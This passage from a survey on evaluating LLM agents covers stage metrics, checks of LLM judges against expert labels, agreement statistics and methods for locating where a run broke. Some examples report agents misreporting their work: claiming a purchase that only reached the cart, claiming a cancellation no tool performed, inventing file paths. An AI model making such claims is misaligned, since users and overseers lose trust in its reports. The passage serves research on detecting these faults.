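The judges disagree on how many failures came from planning and how many from implementation, but both found that choosing the wrong data was a minor cause. You can't tell from either set of labels how many failures came from merging, because a bad match between two databases could count as a wrong plan or as faulty implementation.

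Bad matches are also easy for an agent to miss. In a dataset on government spending, the researchers corrupted contract numbers, for instance by replacing 0 with the letter O. A query that joins two tables on such numbers may drop the records that don't match without producing an error message. When the agents had a hint about the corruption, they made many calls to sort it out. Without the hint, they never discovered it and returned wrong answers, and the Gemini agent's calls fell from 49 to 23 per run.

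The benchmark's scoring would miss some consolidation errors too. Its scripts accept a response that contains the whole correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information. They therefore measure the merged table's recall but not its precision, so an agent that listed the five correct books and ten wrong ones would pass.

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) scores earlier parts of the same work on 815 tasks, most of which need several databases. In one task, the agent must find a film's title in one database and use it to look up a song in another. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results at each stage in one setting. Half points appear because the researchers scored the two possible meanings of each ambiguous task separately.

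| Requirement | Tasks that still pass | Lost at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Selects exactly the right databases | 482.5 | 332.5 |
| Also plans the right structure, including which result feeds which query | 282 | 200.5 |
| Also gets every query right | 94 | 188 |

Some losses have causes other than poor reasoning. The structure check requires the agent to label the task type correctly, and in this setting the agent could not ask what an ambiguous request meant. Scoring stops once the queries have run, so it does not cover the final answer the agent writes from their results.

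### Are the measures for this stage less developed?

Evaluators have fewer tested measures for merging data than for planning or tool use. A reference plan is a short list and a correct tool call has a few arguments, but a reference merge may need hundreds of rows for a single question. Steiner and Bizer note that the field lacks challenging benchmarks with correct answers for every step of data integration, including entity matching and data fusion.

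Their own study shows how uneven the measures are. They used GPT-5.2 to configure software that merges three datasets on each of three subjects (video games, companies and music) and compared it with versions that graduate students had configured by hand:

| Step | Measure | GPT-5.2 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema matching | F1 over matched columns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value normalization | Share of values converted | 92% for categories, 96% for dates, numbers and the like | Not reported |
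| Entity matching | F1 over pairs of records | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Data fusion | Share of merged values that are correct | 0.76 (0.77 with web search) | 0.80 |

The normalization figures count conversions, whether or not they are correct. An album length of "2000" may be recorded as 2,000 minutes, although the value was almost certainly in seconds. The fusion scores are based on only 15 to 23 items per subject, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and the students could be due to chance. The researchers had no reference table for the full output, so they compared features such as size. GPT-5.2's version of the company data had 12,768 records and the students' had 11,517. GPT-5.2 may have missed matches, or the students may have merged records of different companies.

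These scores are for software that processes whole datasets, but an evaluator could apply them to an agent. In an ordinary run, a missing row may come from a failed search or a bad merge. To test merging alone, the evaluator would give the agent correct tool results and compare its merged table with an expert's. Vasudevan and colleagues isolated execution in a similar way by giving their healthcare agents a pre-checked route.

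## How are the metrics checked against human experts?

A metric can be wrong too. A matching rule may reject a sound plan, and an LLM judge may overlook a bad merge. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people who know the task to assess the same runs, then compare those verdicts with the metric's. This expert ground truth takes several forms:

| Form | What the experts provide | What it can check | What it leaves open |
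|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plan | A good sequence of steps, like the one FinOps specialists helped write for IBM | Whether a plan metric gives a known good plan a high score | Whether other plans would also work |
| Step labels | "Correct" or "incorrect" for each step | Whether a metric recognises a bad step | How serious the mistake was |
| Annotated errors | The place, type and description of each error | How many known errors a judge finds, and whether it points to the right step | Whether an extra flag is a false alarm, unless the list is complete |
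| Scores | A verdict or rating for a whole run or one stage | Whether a judge is as strict as an expert and ranks runs in the same order | Whether the judge had the right reasons |

Suppose a call fetched invoices dated in March instead of invoices for March's use. An expert labeling steps would mark the call as incorrect. An expert annotating errors would also note that the date field was wrong and made the total $6,000 too low. An expert giving scores might rate tool use 2 out of 5, but a judge could give the same score for an unrelated reason.

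### Strict rules and lenient judges

The simplest check covers only whether a run succeeded. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks such as shopping and updating IT records. Six experts marked whether each run succeeded, caused side effects, or got stuck in a loop. A second expert also judged success for one group of runs and agreed with the first on 89.3 per cent of them.

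The benchmarks' own rules recognised only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs. For example, when asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the bare name.

LLM judges made the opposite mistake. At least 30 per cent of the runs that each judge passed had failed. In one run, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Judges also tended to accept an agent's claim that it had finished.

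These errors affected the ranking of the agents. On WebArena's web tasks, the success rates were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 18% |

The judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The judges are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The study still shows why each metric needs its own check. A GPT-4o mini judge was right 62 per cent of the time when it marked a run as successful, but 7 per cent of the time when it reported a side effect.

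### Labels inside the run

To check a metric for one stage, researchers need labels for individual steps. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 annotated traces of agents answering research questions from GAIA or repairing bugs from SWE-bench. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging read the traces. For each error, they recorded the step where it occurred, its type (from a list of about 20), the evidence, a description, and its impact (low, medium or high). They also rated each run from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, instruction following and planning.

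In one of the errors, the agent wrote that it would now call the search agent, but its code only printed the task description.

The annotators found 841 errors, between five and six per trace. Annotating a trace took 30 to 40 minutes, and each of the four rounds of checking took another 20. At nearly two hours per trace, the whole set took about 280 hours.

The annotators did not look up facts outside the trace, so the list of errors can miss a false statement that the agent copied from a web page. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42 per cent of the listed errors, partly because the researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on output length, to provoke mistakes.

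Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, labelled ReAct traces in a different way, by correcting the agent as it worked. Their 485 tasks use up to eleven tools, including web search, a calculator and stock prices. According to Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*, about 85 per cent of the tasks need at least three tools. Each task went through the same procedure:

1. A language model wrote a plan, and an annotator corrected it if necessary.
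2. The model wrote one ReAct step: a thought, a tool and its arguments.
3. The annotator marked each of the three parts as correct or incorrect and rewrote any incorrect part.
4. The model continued from the corrected step until it reached the answer.

This produced 1,731 step labels and a complete, correct trace for every task. The researchers and three trusted annotators then reviewed all the tasks. Finally, they ran four models and rechecked every task on which all four disagreed with the reference answer.

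The annotator corrected each mistake immediately, so later steps weren't affected by it. This makes the labels easy to interpret, but they can't be used to test whether a metric distinguishes an original mistake from the errors it causes.

Nath and colleagues tested 16 models as judges by showing them an incorrect step next to its correction. The best, o1-preview, scored 80 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Judging real traces is harder because the model has to detect an incorrect step without seeing a better version.

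Good step scores can also mislead when combined badly. Nath and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4o labels to score steps, then used it to pick the best of 30 runs on each task. The chosen run was correct 60 per cent of the time when they ranked runs by their highest-scoring step, but only 24 per cent when they used the lowest-scoring step, because that penalised agents that had made a mistake and recovered.

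*Annotrace* (2026) describes a tool that speeds up labelling by having a language model draft the step labels for people to correct. In its example, an agent reached the right answer after eight wasted search cycles, which a single label for the whole run would have hidden. However, a person who sees a plausible draft label may accept it without checking.

### Agreement beyond chance

Experts make mistakes too, so researchers usually measure the agreement between them. Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers go over 63 of the TRAIL traces. The reviewers changed the labels on between 5 and 6 per cent of the steps, which the team takes as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers were revising existing labels, which may have influenced them.

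Two people can also often agree by chance, because most steps contain no error. About 29 per cent of the steps in TRAIL have one. Two people who each marked 29 per cent of the steps at random would still agree on 0.29² + 0.71² ≈ 59 per cent of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Two people who agreed on 90 per cent of these steps would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.76.

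Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and for numerical scores. It compares the disagreement about the same trace with the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

For numerical scores, Dₒ is typically the average squared difference between two scores for the same trace, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores. Suppose a judge scores two traces twice each, giving 0 and 1 to the first and 3 and 3 to the second. Then Dₒ = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Averaging over all six pairs of scores gives Dₑ = 27/6 = 4.5, so α = 1 − 0.5/4.5 ≈ 0.89. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

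An automatic evaluator can agree with experts on the overall result but often disagree with them on an important quality. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, tested EvalAgent, a program that writes evaluation code for agents. Three experts compared its output with a simpler program's in 40 cases, without knowing which was which. The experts agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.92. An automatic evaluator picked the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of the 40 cases, but agreed with them on which evaluation plan was better in only 20.

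The evaluator agreed with the experts on 150 of 200 judgements across five qualities. The experts preferred EvalAgent 79.5 per cent of the time, so if that figure refers to the same 200 judgements, an evaluator that always chose EvalAgent would have agreed with them about 159 times.

### Agent GPA

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used TRAIL to test the specialised judges of the Agent GPA framework. The researchers, most of them at the software company Snowflake, defined seven metrics. One of them, Goal Fulfillment, concerns the final result. They report TRAIL results for the other six:

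| Judge | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Plan Quality | Flaws in the plan, whatever the agent then did |
| Plan Adherence | Actions that depart from the plan |
| Tool Selection | An unsuitable tool for the step |
| Tool Calling | Wrong or invalid arguments, and misread results |
| Logical Consistency | Claims without support in earlier steps, and ignored instructions |
| Execution Efficiency | Repeated or wasteful steps |

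All six judges run on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with different prompts. Each prompt defines the metric, describes the agent and gives one or two examples of annotated errors. Each judge returns a score from 0 to 3, with its reasons and the relevant steps.

The researchers used about half of the 117 GAIA traces to develop the prompts and kept 59 traces, with 281 errors, for the test. Two people assigned every error to one or more of the judges, and a third checked the assignments. Three people then read the judges' output and decided whether it identified each error and cited the right step. For comparison, the researchers also ran TRAIL's general judge, which looks for every type of error with a single prompt:

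| Method | Errors found | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Six specialised judges | 267 of 281 (95%) | 241 of 281 (86%) |
| General judge with a description of the agent | 154 of 281 (55%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| General judge without the description | 151 of 281 (54%) | 87 of 281 (31%) |

The specialised judges found all 129 high-impact errors, 92 of the 95 with medium impact and 46 of the 57 with low impact.

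Jia and colleagues credit the division of labour, because describing the agent to the general judge barely increased the number of errors it found. But six judges together read the trace six times and write much more about it, which could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could run the general judge six times and pool its findings.

The judges differed a lot. In the next table, recall is the share of a judge's assigned errors that it found. Score agreement is the share of traces on which the judge and a person gave the same score, counting 1 and 2 as the same. Alpha measures how consistently the judge scored the same traces in five runs.

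| Judge | Errors | Recall | Precision | Located | Score agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Consistency | 140 | 83% | 76% | 72% | 88% | 0.73 |
| Tool Calling | 128 | 97% | 88% | 41% | 73% | 0.88 |
| Execution Efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% | 83% | 36% | 0.93 |
| Tool Selection | 104 | 97% | 65% | 64% | 87% | 0.91 |
| Plan Adherence | 65 | 89% | 52% | 86% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Plan Quality | 14 | 71% | 37% | 57% | 70% | 0.63 |

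The Tool Calling metric detected almost every error assigned to it but identified the location of fewer than half, so an engineer would often have to search the trace for the faulty call.

The Execution Efficiency judge was the most consistent but agreed least with people. A judge can repeat the same mistake, so consistency does not show that its scores are right. Jia and colleagues suspect that this judge lowered its scores for errors unrelated to efficiency. Its scores still correlated with the human scores at 0.62, so it may be useful for ranking traces even though it is too harsh.

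Some of the statistics conflict. The text gives an average alpha of 0.77, but the six values in the table average 0.82. The appendix reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between the Execution Efficiency judge and people. Ordinary kappa can't exceed the raw agreement, which was 36 per cent, so the researchers must have used different score categories or weighted kappa.

They also tested two of the judges on 17 traces from a Snowflake agent that analyses data. The Execution Efficiency judge agreed with people on 15 of them. However, its instructions for this test were to focus on whether the database query matched the user's request, so it was measuring something different under the same name.

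Plan Quality was the least consistent judge. The researchers used a program to rewrite its prompt repeatedly to reduce the variation between runs, and alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81. The new prompts had more detailed scoring criteria. A team that does this should check the rewritten judge against the experts again, because a prompt can make scores more stable without making them more accurate.

### How much does the 95 per cent prove?

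The Plan Quality figures show how little evidence some of these percentages rest on. The exact recall is 0.714 and the precision 0.370, with 14 errors to find:

- errors found: 0.714 × 14 ≈ 10
- all flags: 10 / 0.370 ≈ 27
- flags that match none of the 14 errors: 27 − 10 = 17

The Wilson interval for 10 out of 14 is 45 to 88 per cent, so the judge might miss anywhere from one in eight planning errors to about half of them.

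The 17 unmatched flags seem to be errors on the experts' list that people had assigned to other judges. The judge's reported accuracy of 0.925 equals (281 − 4 − 17) / 281, or 4 missed errors and 17 wrong flags among 281 items. The same calculation works for all six judges, so the items seem to be the 281 errors on the experts' list. If so, precision measures how often a judge's flags fall within its own subject, not how often it flags a step that was fine.

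Jia and colleagues instead attribute the low precision to gaps in the experts' list. They found that the judges had flagged real errors missing from it, which would lower the judges' measured precision. But if the calculation above is right, the figures exclude all flags for unlisted problems, real or not. In that case, the test shows that the judges find most known errors, but their false alarm rate remains unknown. Measuring it would require checking a sample of the unlisted flags.

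The 95 per cent figure also depends on what counts as finding an error. The people who decided this could already see the judges' output. A reader who knows what the error was may accept a vague remark in a long critique as a match.

A second count, in which another language model decided on the matches, suggests that this matters. With the same prompts, Tool Calling's recall fell from 96.9 to 78.6 per cent, or from 124 errors found to about 101. Plan Quality's recall fell from 71.4 to 52.4 per cent. Logical Consistency's stayed at about 83 per cent, so the model was not stricter on every metric. It isn't clear which count is more accurate, because people may have been generous and the model may have missed valid matches that were worded differently.

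Good results on one agent may not carry over to another. On the coding traces, where the model again decided on the matches, the Tool Calling judge caught 71 per cent of the errors it was meant to find when given only the general definition of the metric, and 56 per cent when given hand-written instructions for the coding agent. Automatic prompt tuning raised this to 85 per cent.

### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

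An incomplete list is less of a problem if the researcher creates the errors. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where a script handles every refund request correctly. Another program then changes one step of a correct run and replays the rest, so the location and type of each fault are known exactly. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

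Four of the types leave the final reply exactly as it was:

- The agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.
- It requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist.
- It pays a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible.
- It refunds the wrong amount.

A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect these faults. Yet one such judge, running on the small model Qwen2.5-14B, flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of them, depending on the type. It had flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

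Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ when the reply is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reads the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | About 0 |

By recall alone, the Llama judge would look like the best of the three, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

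The wording of the task also mattered. When Qwen could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on these faults was 0.69.

Even the judge that checked every step rarely noticed when the agent followed the procedure but added a false sentence to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that no tool output mentions. The program used four such sentences. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A team that uses this kind of judge probably needs to check the reply against the tool results separately.

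Artificial faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. When Qwen itself ran the support desk for 60 cases, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program created. Experts who read real traces can tell researchers which kinds of fault are worth simulating.

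### One judge call per trace

Running six judges on every trace is expensive. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* tests a method that needs only a single judge call. Software first marks the steps whose output looks like a warning or an error. It then removes repeated text and shortens long outputs until the trace fits in 50,000 characters, keeping more text from the marked steps. The judge receives this shortened trace with a rubric (a set of written scoring criteria) and returns scores, likely causes and a list of steps where the run may have failed.

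The researchers compared the method with AgentRx, which makes several calls per trace. They used 73 failed runs in which people had marked the failures: 44 from Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system, and 29 from the retail tasks of τ-bench. Neighbouring failed steps counted as one failure, and a method matched it by naming a step no more than three steps away. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the results were:

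| Measure | One call | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Failures matched, Magentic-One | 64 of 77 (83%) | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Failures matched, retail | 23 of 28 (82%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Cost of all 73 runs | $0.42 | $2.46 |
| Total time | 31 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |

The paper calls these matches "alignment" instead of accuracy, because a step outside the marked region may still show a real problem. In one retail run, the customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent cancelled the whole order at step 33, where the human annotator placed the failure. AgentRx placed it at step 11, where the agent broke an unrelated rule by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

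The scoring favours methods that name many steps, because it counts how many human-marked failures a method matched and doesn't penalise extra steps. Each named step also covers seven positions in the trace. In the garden hose example, the single-call judge named steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx named only one step. The comparison would be fairer if both methods could name the same number of steps.

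All 73 runs had failed, so the test can't show how often the single-call judge would find fault with a successful run. Huawei already uses the method on an agent that investigates cloud failures. That agent's traces have no step labels, so the researchers could only inspect some of the results by hand, which they found plausible.

### What should a team report?

A team that validates a metric should publish enough for others to judge how far to trust it:

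- Who labelled the runs, whether they had seen the metric's output, and how well they agreed with one another. The team should use the same statistic for agreement among the experts and between the experts and the metric.
- The rule for deciding that a judge has found an expert's error, with examples of close cases.
- Recall and precision for each metric separately, with the counts behind them.
- How often the metric flags runs or steps that experts consider correct, and how many flags for unlisted problems turn out to be real.
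- The score that a trivial method would get, such as flagging every run.
- The variation between repeated runs, with the exact model, prompt and software version. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer software with the same prompt, its recall on the faults that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76 per cent to 20–26 per cent.
- Which traces the team used to write the prompt, since results on those traces will look too good.

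The team should also estimate precision for the share of faulty runs it expects in practice. If b is that share, r is the recall and f is the share of clean runs that the judge flags, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In Mohammadi's test, three quarters of the runs were faulty. The step-checking judge had a recall of 0.857 and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of real runs were faulty, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, could be anywhere between about 55 and 100 per cent. To raise the lower figure to 90 per cent, the judge would have to check about 740 clean runs without a false alarm.

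## How do the scores lead to the step where a run broke?

Stage scores from many runs show which stage of an agent is weakest. An evaluator can then read failed runs to find the step where that stage went wrong, and rerun them with that step corrected to check whether the error caused the failure.

### Finding the weak stage

Suppose a cloud-cost agent makes 100 runs. It writes a correct plan in 90 of them. It carries out the plan, including the tool calls, without error in 54 of those 90, and merges the data correctly in 50 of those 54.

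| Stage | Runs that reach it without a fault | Runs that pass it | Share of all runs | Share of the runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Execution | 90 | 54 | 54% | 60% |
| Merging | 54 | 50 | 50% | 93% |

Execution is the weak stage, since 36 of the 90 runs with a good plan fail there. Merging passes the smallest share of all runs only because every earlier failure also counts against it, and perfecting it would add at most four correct runs.

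The rates in the last column multiply to give the overall success rate:

P(success) = P(plan) × P(execution | plan) × P(merge | plan, execution) = 90/100 × 54/90 × 50/54 = 50%.

If execution were perfect and nothing else changed, the agent would succeed in 90/100 × 50/54 ≈ 83 per cent of runs. Perfect planning would give only 56 per cent. The 83 per cent is probably too high, because the runs that now fail at execution may involve harder requests, whose data are also harder to merge.

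Later stages have fewer runs to measure, so their rates are less certain. Here the Wilson intervals are 50 to 70 per cent for execution and 82 to 97 per cent for merging, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

To calculate these rates, an evaluator needs to know which stages each run passed. Vo and colleagues published only averages, so readers can't tell how often the IBM agent merged data badly after retrieving everything correctly. An evaluator should also separately count runs that failed a stage but still reached the right answer.

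### Finding the first wrong step

Once the evaluator knows the weak stage, the next job is to find where individual runs went wrong. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested how well language models can do this. They had five models attempt 200 tasks from HotpotQA, GAIA, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and τ²-bench, which produced 1,000 runs. Two people then independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps:

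| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | The agent reads a tool's output correctly |
| 0 | Reasonable, but makes little difference | The agent opens a sensible link and the page no longer exists |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | The agent repeats a failed call without changing anything |

Every step that depends on an earlier error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The two people agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

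Step accuracy is the share of steps that a judge labels the same way as the human annotators. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the annotators give the first −1 label to the same step, or in which neither finds an error. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, had a step accuracy of 81.6 per cent and a first-error accuracy of 65.8 per cent.

Because of the rule about later steps, a judge can label most steps correctly even when it locates the failure too late. If a ten-step run breaks at step 4 and never recovers, steps 4 to 10 are all −1. A judge that assigns −1 only from step 6 onward still labels eight of the ten steps correctly, but an engineer who trusted it would start looking at step 6 instead of step 4.

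First-error accuracy can also overstate how well a judge finds errors, because a judge that never reports an error gets full credit for every error-free run. The judges in this test used +1 too often, so their accuracy on runs that contained an error was probably below 65.8 per cent.

On the longest quarter of the traces, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22, depending on the model.

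The position of the first error also varied with the task. On HotpotQA and GAIA it was often the first step, typically a badly formatted tool call. On τ²-bench it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request from the customer. The weakest agent, running on Qwen3-4B, had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks, so that share is a poor way to compare agents.

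### From Who&When to AgentRx

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, looked for the step that decided the outcome, whether or not it was the first mistake. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ₜ be the same run after someone corrects step t and the later steps change accordingly. The decisive error is at

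t* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′ₜ) = 0},

the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. The researchers did not carry out these corrections. Three experts read the logs and judged which correction would have changed the result. It took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

The best automatic methods of the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. On runs from Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was 8.8 per cent.

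Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, relabelled 44 of the Magentic-One runs and added others, for a total of 170 failed runs. Human annotators marked every failure in each run, then chose the critical one, the first from which the agent did not recover. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89.

AgentRx looks for the critical step in five stages:

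1. Software converts the trace into a standard format.
2. A language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' formats and the company's policy, if there is one, and apply to the whole run. The model writes others at each step, based on the task and the trace so far.
3. At each step, code or a language model checks every constraint that applies.
4. Each violation goes into a log with the evidence for it.
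5. An LLM judge reads the trace, usually with the log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and names the critical step and its category.

A constraint has a guard, which sets when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. In one run, an agent told a customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. The guard picked out the step that reported this number, and the assertion failed because the number did not match a count of the options in the tool's output. For the agent that fetched invoices dated in March, a useful constraint would require it to filter by usage date whenever a question is about a month's use.

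The judge chooses from nine categories. The people who labelled the runs had used the same ones:

| Category of the critical failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misreads a tool's output | 52 |
| Departs from instructions or the plan | 41 |
| Lacks information that the user did not give | 21 |
| Invents or drops information | 17 |
| Misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong thing | 13 |
| Meets a safety rule or access restriction | 10 |
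| Meets a system fault, such as a lost connection | 8 |
| Has no tool for the request | 6 |
| Makes an invalid tool call | 1 |

These counts come from the published percentages, which account for 169 of the 170 runs. An invalid call was almost never the critical failure, probably because the error message gives the agent a chance to try again, whereas a misread result produces no error message.

The next table compares AgentRx with a plain GPT-5 judge, which read the trace without the constraints or the checklist. The percentages are the share of runs in which each named the exact critical step:

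| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Plain judge | AgentRx, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, which investigates cloud faults | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The last column takes the best of several settings in each row, which slightly overstates AgentRx's performance. On Flash, the best setting used only the checklist, and adding the constraints lowered the score back to 80.2 per cent. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 75 per cent, is a relative gain over the method from Who&When. The gain over a plain judge is between 2 and 13 percentage points.

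Comparing the 36.4 per cent on Magentic-One with the 8.8 per cent from 2025 gives a rough idea of progress, because the labels are new and the set is smaller.

AgentRx can still select a later symptom instead of the step where the run broke. In one Magentic-One run, the agent that directs the others treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned the rest of the work on that basis. AgentRx instead selected a safety block near the end of the run. On τ-bench, the most common critical failure is that the user did not give enough information, and AgentRx's judge never identified this category correctly in the setting for which the paper gives results by category.

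### Why the first error may not be the decisive one

Suppose the cloud-cost agent misspells an application's name at step 2, gets an error message and corrects the name at step 3. At step 5 it filters costs by invoice date, and as a result it reports February's cost as March's at step 9. An engineer needs to repair step 5, even though the first error is at step 2 and the wrong answer appears at step 9.

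*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of runs. In 38.5 per cent it never detected the mistake. Invalid actions were the most common type of error, but they mostly followed from an earlier one. The errors that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

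Even an expert label can mark an error that the agent later corrected. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the label marked a failure in the web-browsing agent. The system recovered from that failure by switching to the file-reading agent, but later invented a file path and did not recover.

*PIVOT* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest decision at which another choice would plausibly have led to a correct result. It worked backwards from wrong answers and found that the most common fault was ignoring information the agent already had. But two careful readers can choose different steps because the definition depends on what would "plausibly" have happened.

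### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

To test whether a step or a stage caused a failure, an evaluator can replace it with a correct version and let the agent continue. The evaluator also has to rerun the agent without the correction, because agents vary and some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt. The effect of the correction is

success rate with the correction − success rate without it.

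Suppose the evaluator takes the 36 runs that failed at execution and supplies the correct tool results, and 27 (75 per cent) then succeed. If 9 of the 36 (25 per cent) also succeed when the agent tries again without the correction, the correction accounts for only 50 percentage points.

The BABA-Bench team corrected a whole stage in this way with its pre-checked routes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a similar test on coding agents that repair a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 36.5 per cent of the bugs when they had to build on their own earlier edits, and 58.9 per cent when they started each bug from a correct copy. Earlier mistakes therefore caused many of the later failures.

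To correct a step, the evaluator has to restore the environment as well as the trace. If an agent has paid a refund by mistake, editing the trace does not return the money, and the agent would continue with a record that no longer matches the account.

Restoring the state of a run exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state several times and continued with a fixed script. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all cases, so an evaluator who compared only outcomes would have missed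 the differences. The script used no language model, so the study does not show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used reruns to check the labels that judges give. For each step t of a failed run, they estimated V(hₜ), the probability that the agent would succeed if it continued from there with its remaining steps. The drop at step t is

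Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. In one run, an agent repairing the matplotlib plotting library made a search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. Before the search, 9 of 32 reruns succeeded. After it, none of 32 did, although a reader would see nothing wrong with the search itself.

The researchers measured 47 failed runs by an agent on Qwen3.6-27B, using an average of 331 reruns for each. They asked four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) to name the first mistake in each run. The judges named a step in 162 of their 188 answers. The probability of success did not drop at 66 per cent of those steps, and only 7 answers named the decisive step. The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

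This is strong evidence against treating a judge's label as a cause, but some of the labels may be more accurate than they look. With as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, random variation can hide a small drop. A real mistake can also produce no drop if the agent was almost certain to make it. If the cloud-cost agent always filters by invoice date, its chance of success is already zero before step 5 and can't drop there, even though correcting step 5 would make the run succeed.

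Some failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the probability of success declined over several steps, and none of them accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated the method on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28 per cent of the time, even with hundreds of reruns. They recommend looking instead for the point of no return, after which the agent almost never succeeds.

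A cause found in one run may also be specific to that run. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes checking this with new tests that keep the suspected cause but change the task. For example, an agent might analyse some data but fail to save the CSV file, then in a new test query a database but fail to save the JSON file. In both cases it finished the calculation without delivering the result, so one repair might fix both.

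### Is the model at fault, or the software around it?

A run can also break because of the harness. An agent that stops too early may have a poor model, or its instructions may encourage it to stop. An engineer can find out which by keeping the model and changing the harness.

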